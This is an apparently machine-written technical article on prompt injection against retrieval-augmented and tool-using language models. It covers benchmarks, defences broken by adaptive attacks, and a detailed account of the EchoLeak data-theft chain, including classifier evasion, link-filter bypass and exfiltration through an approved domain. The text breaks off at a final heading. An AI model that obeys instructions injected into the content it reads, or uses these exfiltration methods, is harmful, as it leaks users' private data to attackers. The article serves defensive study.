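# Security of language models that retrieve documents and call tools: provenance tracking, sandboxing and the limits of formal verification

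## How language models read outside documents and call tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it can draw only on what training left in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and it can only produce text. Most products therefore surround the model with ordinary software that fetches documents and carries out actions at its request, such as searching a mailbox, running code or paying a bill. This creates a security problem because the documents come from many authors, some of them hostile, and the model reads them in the same stream of text as its user's request. A sentence written by a stranger can therefore determine which file is sent outside the company or which account receives a payment. Engineers have responded with records of where each passage came from, labels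 that follow data through a run, policy checks on tool calls, and sandboxes, which confine the code that tools execute. Researchers have also proved that certain attacks cannot succeed against some designs, given assumptions about the software around the model.

### From a question to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, gives a model passages from an outside collection before it answers a query. For example, the query might be an employee asking her company's assistant how much parental leave she can take. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered answer.

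Before she asks her question, the company has picked its sources: the staff handbook, an internal wiki, a shared drive and perhaps some public pages on employment law. An ingestion program has extracted the text from each file and split it into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves individually. Small chunks match a question precisely but lose the surrounding sentences that explain them. Large chunks bring in irrelevant text and use up more of the limited amount a model can read at once. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap so that a rule and its exception are less likely to be separated.

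An embedding model, usually a neural network much smaller than the language model, then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. It is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The chunks and their vectors go into an index, and the indexed collection is called the corpus.

When the question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them. For a question q and a chunk c with vectors E(q) and E(c),

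sim(q, c) = E(q) · E(c) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(c)‖),

which reaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Comparing the question with every chunk of a large corpus would be slow, so retrievers commonly settle for an approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest vectors without checking them all. Many systems then hand the best candidates to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and the chunk together and reorders the list. Only the top few chunks survive. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote a chunk or whether it is true, and a wiki page that anyone in the company can edit competes on equal terms with the handbook.

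Ordinary code then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for its next output. The code fills a template with the developer's instructions, the remaining chunks and the employee's question. The template may put headings or quotation marks around the chunks, but the model receives these marks as more text. The model generates an answer from the whole context, and the application delivers it, often with links to the source passages.

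### The agent loop

An agent is a language model in a loop that lets it request tool calls and read their results. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the loop and executes the calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager.

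The harness first sends the model a system message with the developer's instructions, the user's message, and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model generates tokens as usual, and here they form a structured request, typically in the data format JSON, that names a tool for searching email and gives the project's name as the argument. The mailbox has not been searched yet. The harness parses the request and determines whether to run it. If it runs the search, it appends the resulting emails to the conversation as a tool message. The model then receives the entire history again, including the emails, and requests a second call to send a message to the manager. The harness runs that call and appends the confirmation. The model's next output is a plain reply to the user, which ends the loop.

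Costa and colleagues also put this in symbols. A model is a function from a message history and a set of tools to one of two things, a tool call or a final answer. A tool f is a function

f : D × str* → D × str,

which takes the current state of the world's data (D) and some text arguments, and returns a new state and a text result. The new state holds the side effects, such as an email in someone else's inbox. The text result goes back to the model. In what Costa and colleagues call the basic planner, the harness runs every call the model requests and copies every result into the history unchanged. Most of the defences for agents change one of those two habits.

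Each message in the history carries a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Before every query, the serving software flattens the history into a single string. The roles remain only as markers in that string, and models do not reliably treat text under a tool marker as mere data. The loop can also contain the RAG pipeline, since an agent can request a corpus search as it would any other tool.

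### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. It specifies how a program called a server announces the data, prompt templates and tools it offers, and how the application requests them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom integration developers otherwise had to write for each new data source.

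A tool call under the Model Context Protocol is a short structured message. A sample request published with the July 2026 version has the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and one argument, the query "otters" (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides whether such a call should go ahead. The host is the application that holds the full conversation and opens a separate connection to each server. Servers are supposed to receive only the information they need and not be able to see into one another.

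A server may attach hints to its tools, for instance that a tool only reads data. The specification requires clients to distrust these hints unless they trust the server. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post also notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the danger of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do.

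### Injection, the confused deputy and the usual threat model

The two most important security properties here are integrity, the protection of data and actions from unauthorised influence, and confidentiality, the protection of data from unauthorised readers. For example, a payment to the wrong account violates integrity, and a leaked mailbox violates confidentiality. Xu and colleagues also track availability, which an attacker violates by making the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions.

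Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow instructions its developer or user never gave. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model to try to override the developer's system message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in data that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a PDF. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) established the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one demonstration, they hid an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and tied a second to a particular search query, so that a model that obeyed the first would fetch the second.

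The office example shows why this works as an attack on permissions. The user may read her mailbox and send mail from it, but a stranger who writes to her may do neither. Suppose the stranger's email contains an instruction to forward her latest message to an outside address. If the model turns that into a tool call and the harness runs it, the call goes out with her authority. Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In SQL injection, user input reaches a database as a command, and programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and input apart. According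 to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks prompt injection may never have such a complete fix.

Research on indirect injection usually assumes a threat model in which the attacker controls some of the content that the system reads but cannot alter the model's weights, the harness or the user's messages. Costa and colleagues also treat the system message and the tool descriptions as trusted. They assume that the attacker cannot watch the model's queries and responses but can see the effects of certain tool calls, since even a web search may show up in a site's visitor statistics. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) call this attacker the "malicious content provider" in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, and note that it need not be a user of the system. They also list outsiders who type prompts, suppliers of tampered packages or plugins,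 insiders, and attackers who have taken over an online service on which the agent relies.

The usual assumptions that tool descriptions and users can be trusted fit some deployments poorly. Trusting tool descriptions makes sense when the application's developer wrote them, but much less when they come from an unknown MCP server. Users may themselves be trying to steal data. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, 16 are about extracting or inferring private material from the corpus, and asking probing questions is a standard way to do it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore keep user input outside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the system's security.

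The table follows an attacker's text along the pipeline and around the loop.

| Point | How the attacker's text gets there |
|---|---|
| Source documents | An outsider edits a public wiki, posts in a forum or publishes a page that the system later collects |
| Ingestion and indexing | The loader carries the text into the corpus, where it waits for later queries |
| Retrieval and ranking | The planted chunk scores close to a question and takes one of the top places |
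| Context assembly | The application pastes the chunk beside the user's question |
| Tool results | A web page, email, file or reply from an online service joins the agent's history |
| Memory | The agent saves text during one run and reads it back in another |
| Tool descriptions | A third-party server supplies them (the usual threat model rules this out) |

Someone who gets a document into a source doesn't need to do anything else, because the system itself passes the text to the model. Planting documents in a corpus to change later answers is called knowledge poisoning, and most research on RAG attacks is about it. Of the 64 papers that Xu and colleagues count, 42 are about attacks that take place before retrieval begins.

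### AgentDojo

Many tests of agent defences use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud storage; a Slack team chat; a travel agency; and a bank. Across the four, the agent has 74 tools, which read and change only simulated data.

A user task is an instruction with code that checks whether the agent carried it out. An injection task is an attacker's goal with its own check. In the banking environment, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, while one attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to an account the attacker chooses. The attack text fills a placeholder in data that an outsider could plausibly have written. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so the designers can put the text where the agent will read it during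 the task.

The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The office suite has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. Slack has 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, for a total of 97 user tasks and 629 test cases. The checks inspect the simulated data after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

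Task utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report it both without an attack (benign utility) and under attack, where a test case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal. One injection task in the travel suite required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did only one of the two, which counted as a failed attack.

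An attack success rate has to be read alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero and is useless. A weak model can also look safe because it performs the attacker's task as badly as the user's, and in the 2024 tests the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Those models are long out of date, and none solved as many as 66% of the tasks even with no attacker present, but the way their scores varied is still instructive. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where outsiders control much of what the tools return. Success also depended heavily on the attack's wording. A generic injection succeeded in 45.8% of all cases, and one that addressed the user by the wrong name in 23.2%. When Debenedetti and colleagues picked the best of four wordings for each case, success rose by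 about another 10%. An attack success rate therefore measures a defence against a particular attack, and a low rate against fixed wording is little evidence that the defence would stop an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different years may be based on different sets of cases. It is still in regular use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four workplaces. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests a guard model that inspects tool calls before they run, reports both measures on AgentDojo and also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks are longer, and some of the instructions in its third-party content are helpful, so a defence that ignores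 every instruction in outside text would lose utility.

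## Why models follow instructions hidden in the text they read

Injections like those in AgentDojo work because a model may carry out a sentence from an email as if the user had typed it. Many security researchers think that neither prompting nor training can reliably prevent this. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, give a recent version of the argument:

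1. Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. Natural language has no grammar that marks part of that sequence as inert.
3. Developers train models to follow instructions, and models follow them wherever they appear.
4. Therefore, nobody can rely on a boundary between instructions and data inside the model.

The claim about a single sequence is a fact about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. To produce a token, a transformer computes attention scores, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the result. The score between positions i and j is

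a(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d,

where the query q_i and the key k_j are vectors of length d that the network computes from the text. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, point out that no term in this formula represents who supplied a token. Role markers don't change that, because they act through the same vectors.

Wording alone doesn't show whether a sentence is an instruction to follow or text to work on. "Please reply by Friday" might be a request to the reader or a line someone wants translated.

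In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect of instruction training. They set up Microsoft's Phi-3 model as a simulated email client, told it never to act on requests inside emails, and asked it for a summary. One email was a friendly note from a colleague asking for a reply to confirm. Although the note was not an attack, the model called the function for sending email.

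The conclusion goes somewhat further than the premises, which show that a standard transformer starts without a boundary and that training has to produce one as a habit. They don't show that the habit can never be good enough, or that no other architecture could contain a real boundary. Narisetty and colleagues themselves say that the defensible claim is "no guarantee", which is weaker than the claim that defences inside the model always fail.

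### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a reliable boundary between commands and data. Suppose a website looks up customers by name. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command in the database language SQL and sends the combined string to the database, which parses any SQL the visitor typed as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder for the name. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before attaching the name. It then treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains, so the program doesn't have to detect malicious names.

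Narisetty and colleagues find that structural changes also worked better than attempts to spot hostile input for other old vulnerabilities. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program, and processors now let the operating system mark memory regions as non-executable. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs text that a visitor supplied, and developers contain this by encoding the text before they display it.

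Prompt injection differs from SQL injection because SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can determine where the command ends and the value begins. A language model has no such parser for English. A database can also store or compare a name without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret every sentence of an email to summarise it. Developers want the email to influence the content of the answer but not the choice of task, and this distinction is hard to state precisely for ordinary language. Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions, for example when she asks it to install a program according to the manual.

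### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Zverev and colleagues turned the missing boundary into something measurable. They treat a model as a function g that takes an instruction argument and a data argument and returns a probability distribution over outputs. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a probe, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task. The separation score is

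sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where + joins two strings, D measures how much two distributions differ, and E averages over many triples (s, d, x). The score is high if the model behaves very differently depending on which argument contains the probe. A model that simply joined its arguments would receive the same string both times, because s + (x + d) = (s + x) + d, and would score zero.

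Comparing full output distributions is impractical, so Zverev and colleagues use probes with a one-word answer, which they call the witness. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The model has answered the probe if "murder" appears in its output. To compute the empirical score, the researchers take the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and find the share that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. A separate utility score is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions.

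Their dataset, SEP, has 9,160 cases. When only the system and user roles separated the two arguments, scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. Larger or newer models in a family tended to do worse, perhaps because they are better at doing two tasks at once. The table gives averages over the seven open models.

| Mitigation | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
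| Best of several prompt templates | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Prompt found by numerical optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, mostly stopped models from following instructions in the data, but it also made them answer fewer of the probes in their instructions. Llama-2's rate, for instance, fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. GPT-4 avoided this trade-off, as a good prompt raised both its utility and its separation, the latter from 20.8% to 95.3%. But GPT-4 had also generated much of the dataset, and even at 95.3% it followed hundreds of probes in the data.

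These models are old, and the test is harsh because a chat model normally should respond to what the user's message contains. It is also lenient, since the probes are harmless questions that nobody optimised to get through. Zverev and colleagues note that experiments can't prove a separation impossible, but they guessed that a solution would need a change in architecture. Researchers who have since tried changing the architecture still use the benchmark, and *ASIDE* (2025) uses the SEP score as its main measure.

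### Marking, training and filtering

The easiest defence to add is spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text and tells the model to treat the text between them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the model reads it last. Both methods add tokens to the same sequence as the outside text and depend on the model following the added instructions.

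Models differ a lot in how often they follow hidden instructions. Pai (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested injections that imitate the surrounding document and contain no obvious override command. In one, a made-up analyst's comment claimed that a fairly risky fund was low-risk. Spotlighting reduced attack success from 14.4% to 6.7% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but on Llama 3.1 8B the rate was 22.2% without it and 23.3% with it. Having another model paraphrase the document first helped more, lowering the rate to 4.4% on Haiku and 10.0% on Llama. Each figure comes from 90 trials, and the attacks were not designed to survive paraphrasing.

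The fund example also shows a limit of separating instructions from data. The analyst's comment is a false statement, not an instruction, so a model could still repeat it even if the separation were perfect.

Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches a model to prioritise the developer's messages over the user's, and both over tool results. GPT-4o-mini had this training, but Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which existing attacks, not adapted to the defence, succeeded against it 68% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks.

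StruQ (structured queries) reserves certain tokens for marking the instruction block and the data block. It fine-tunes the model on examples with injections in the data, so that the model learns to follow instructions only in the instruction block. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains the model on a good and a bad answer to the same input and raises the probability of the good one, in this case the answer that ignores the injection. Both methods leave the transformer architecture unchanged, and what the model learns depends on the attacks in the training set.

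Other developers leave the model unchanged and add a detector. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known injections. Data Sentinel instead asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming document. If the key fails to appear, it flags the document, because the model must have followed something in the document instead. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the document.

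### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers of such defences have often reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain forbidden output.

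Every attack repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to propose better texts. Nasr and colleagues built one version that follows the model's gradients, one that trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one that mutates texts in an evolutionary search. They also held an online competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the method that seemed most likely to work, and they verified all the successful attacks by hand. They mostly kept the benchmark from each defence's original paper, so readers can't use the figures below to rank the defences.

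| Defence | Approach | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
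| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The attacks on the two jailbreak defences reached success rates of 98% and 100%. Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues could compare the automated search directly with the participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

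The fine-tuned models mostly failed on text that imitated a system message, even though their training was meant to teach them to tell such text from a real one. Detectors struggled because many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, and a classifier that doesn't know the user's task has little evidence that such a note is malicious. A stricter threshold would catch more injections but also flag more harmless documents.

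Each attack counted in a 95% success rate here is a whole search with many tries, so the figure doesn't mean that 95 of 100 hostile emails would work. The search also received feedback that an outsider often lacks, such as a detector's confidence score. However, an attacker can often open an account on a commercial product and practise on it. Experiments can't settle whether every defence of this type must fail, so that question remains open. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. Many researchers have meanwhile turned to enforcement outside the model, where ordinary code decides which tool calls may run.

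### Repeated attempts

Model developers now publish their own attack success rates, usually for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Anthropic's November 2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models did worse. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic's chart showed rates of 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

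Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the series for Opus 4.5 to a test of coding agents. Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, uses one, ten and a hundred attempts for a tool-use benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan had collected attacks from expert participants in a competition and kept those that worked on several models. The coding test in the same card used Shade, an automated attacker from the same firm. When the model used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before it acts, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without it, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%.

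If every attempt had the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.047, this comes to 38.2% for ten attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%, and 99.2% for a hundred, far above the measured 63.0%.

The most likely reason is that some test cases are much harder to attack than others. If case i has its own success probability p_i, the expected rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all cases. This average cannot exceed the simple formula's value at the mean of the p_i, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p. A crude mixture fits the data. If attacks never work in 37% of the cases and work with a probability of about 7.5% per attempt in the rest, the rates would be 4.7%, about 34% and 63%.

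Other mixtures would fit about as well but have different implications for an attacker who keeps trying. Under the crude mixture, the success rate stops rising after the hundredth attempt because the attack has already succeeded in every vulnerable case. If the hard cases have a small but positive probability of success, the rate keeps rising. Attempts may also resemble one another and so fail together, while an attacker who learns from failures can do better than any fixed p would imply.

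The next table applies the same calculation to later figures. The data for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from VentureBeat. The data for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's system card of July 2026. In that card, Anthropic replaced the old Gray Swan benchmark, on which Claude models had stopped improving measurably, with a newer one for indirect injection. All the Claude figures were measured without additional safeguards.

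| Model and test | Per attempt | Measured after k attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% (k = 100) | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 10.0% (k = 200) | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% (k = 200) | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% (k = 15) | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% (k = 15) | 3% |
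| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 32.5%, or 13 of 40 scenarios (k = 200) | 67% |

Progress on the newer benchmark looks real, since the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. However, Gray Swan and its partners had gathered the benchmark's 1,130 attacks by testing other models. Although Anthropic lists the coding test under adaptive attackers, it has a similar weakness, because Shade optimised its attacks on earlier models and Anthropic then ran them on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might well do better. In the coding test, Anthropic also switched on probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 to 4.

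Test results that show zero successful attacks need particularly careful interpretation. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. A few months later, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded in 78.6% of cases, and in 57.1% even with safeguards. The attacker may have changed between the two system cards, so the newer model wasn't necessarily weaker. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a result that depends on Anthropic's added safeguards. Those scenarios aren't a random sample of what attackers will try, but even if they were, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

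Safeguards lower the rates. In an earlier browser test, where the attacker had 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. But a low rate per attempt is less reassuring when one hostile web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page whose injection works 0.2% of the time, about 20 will follow its instructions.

### Transformers with origin labels

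The argument starts from the lack of any term for a token's source, which Zhang and colleagues try to supply. In their September 2026 design, the application gives every token a ring number before the model runs. Ring 0 is for the developer's system message, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user and other permitted content, and ring 3 for untrusted outside text. An attacker who writes ring 3 text cannot change its ring number.

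The label enters the network in two places. A learned vector for the ring, multiplied by a learned scale, joins each token's usual vector at the input. And the attention score gets an extra term:

a(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + B(r_i, r_j),

where r_i and r_j are the rings of the two tokens and B is a four-by-four table of learned numbers that all layers share. Training on injections starts with B at −δ, a large negative number, where a token from the model or the user attends to a ring 3 token, and at zero everywhere else. The network exponentiates the scores to get attention weights, so the penalty multiplies an untrusted token's weight by e^(−δ) before normalisation. With δ = 10, for example, the token would count about 22,000 times less than it otherwise would.

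This measure is stronger than a marker in the prompt, because the model can't overlook it and the attacker can't forge it. But the penalty is finite, and the attacker's words still determine the key k_j, so wording that matches the model's queries unusually well could in principle regain some influence.

Zhang and colleagues added these components to four open models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. They retrained the models first on about 105,000 ordinary examples and then on 60,200 examples that taught them to ignore ring 3. Attacks then succeeded less than 0.7% of the time on held-out cases modelled on SEP, and at most 0.05% of the time on three datasets with other tasks and styles of injection. The retrained models remained about as generally useful as the originals, except for Mistral-7B, whose answers were rated better than the original's only 42.7% of the time by a judging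 model.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did as well as the architecture on the SEP cases, but in one of the unfamiliar datasets it let through 2.3% of attacks on Llama-3-8B and 17.8% on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.03% for the labelled versions of both. Zhang and colleagues also set B to zero in the finished models, and attack success on Llama-3-8B rose to between 68% and 90%. This confirms that the trained model relies on B, but a model trained without B would have learned differently, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is a fairer test of what the architecture contributes.

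They attacked the defended Llama-3-8B themselves, using two published methods that require full access to the weights. One succeeded 1.44% of the time, compared with 50.71% on the undefended model. For the other, the paper's table gives 1.56% and its text 0.87%, down from about 48%. These are good results, but both methods search for a single text that works across many cases, and no human attackers took part. In the paper's comparison, attacks on Data Sentinel and SecAlign also succeed between zero and 6.9% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues had bypassed Data Sentinel in every case and SecAlign's successor in 96%.

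A more basic problem is deciding which tokens to label untrusted. In the training examples with injections, the document around the injection is in ring 2 and only the injected passage is in ring 3. A real application can track that a web page came from outside, but not which sentence an attacker wrote. If it puts the whole page in ring 3, the model suppresses the useful text along with the attack, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, which helps with a staff handbook but not with a stranger's email that the user wants summarised. They measured usefulness on 805 general requests, which don't test whether the model can answer from text in ring 3.

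An independent test should therefore label whole documents as untrusted, ask questions that only those documents can answer, and report attack success on the same documents. It should give people and search programs knowledge of B and let them adapt their attacks to each case separately. It should also use agents that call tools over many steps. Long runs matter because everything the model writes goes into ring 1. If an injection influences one summary, later steps will read that summary as the model's own text, with no penalty.

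## How a hidden instruction leads to stolen data or a harmful action

A model that follows a stranger's instruction can do only as much damage as its data and tools allow. If it can do nothing but summarise public web pages, the worst result is a bad summary. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data, such as a mailbox or a private code repository
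- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to send data out

An agent can leak data by opening a web page, even if it has no email tool. When a program opens a page, it sends the page's full address to the website, and websites commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address can therefore carry data as well as a destination. If a model opens an attacker's page with a password added to the address, the attacker can read the password in the log. The same leak can happen through the address of an image that loads or a link that the user clicks.

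### Removing one condition

Suppose an assistant can read an employee's mailbox and open web pages. A colleague's message contains the office door code. A stranger sends another message with a hidden instruction to open a page on his website and put the door code in the web address. The employee then asks for a summary of her mail. The table assumes that the model follows every instruction it reads.

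| Change to the assistant | What the model does | What the stranger learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Opens the page with the door code in the address | The door code |
| It can read only a mailbox for public enquiries, with no private messages | Opens the page, but has no code to add | That someone opened the page |
| It receives only messages that colleagues wrote | Summarises the mail without ever seeing the instruction | Nothing |
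| It has no web tool, and its answers appear as plain text | May copy the code into the summary | Nothing, because only the employee sees the summary |

Each change also makes the assistant less useful. An employee who deals with customers wants it to read mail from strangers and may also want it to search the web.

One tool can meet several of the conditions at once. A mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content. Willison's example of a tool that met all three is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The server could read public issues, which are bug reports and requests that an attacker can file. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes), which an attacker could use to get the private data out.

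When a system meets all three conditions, theft is possible but not certain, because the model has to follow the instruction. Willison still advises users to avoid the combination, since he considers a detector that catches 95% of attacks inadequate.

A harmful action requires less than a theft does. The attacker needs only to get text in front of the model and have it use a tool with effects. If the employee's assistant could delete messages, the stranger could have her mailbox emptied without learning anything about its contents. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) records a demonstration in which instructions in calendar invitations or emails made Google's assistant Gemini control smart-home devices. Blocking every way out would not have prevented that. (Sometimes the attacker doesn't even need an instruction, because a false document can lead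 an agent to the wrong action too.)

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using RAG over their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of this material by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

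The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch injections. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the researchers phrased the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also had to retrieve the email, although the attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask. A short email gets one vector and matches few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as leave of absence. That way, many different questions would each be close to at least one chunk. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked, but in their tests it fetched the email for questions on various topics.

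The chunk was then in the context alongside the employee's own documents. It instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there, which could come from retrieved files, earlier messages in the chat or details Copilot had loaded in advance. The sender had no right to read any of this, but Copilot could read it because it was working with the employee's permissions.

Getting the data out took several more steps. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the notation the model uses for formatting. An image written this way also got through, and a browser loads images without waiting for a click. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams service on one of those domains that would fetch any outside address it received. The stolen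 data travelled to the attacker's server through that service.

The safeguards checked the email's wording, the link's notation and the image's domain, but not whether private data was about to reach someone who had no right to it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, about four months after the report, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Copilot now strips links and images of this kind from external content, according to the same paper. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

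The discoverers' accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external emails. Both could be right if Microsoft added the setting with its fix. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly introduced such options.

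Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection used to extract data from a production system, which overstates its novelty. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from the same product, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also started with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, but the user had to click a link before the data left. EchoLeak's main advance was to work without the click.

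### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

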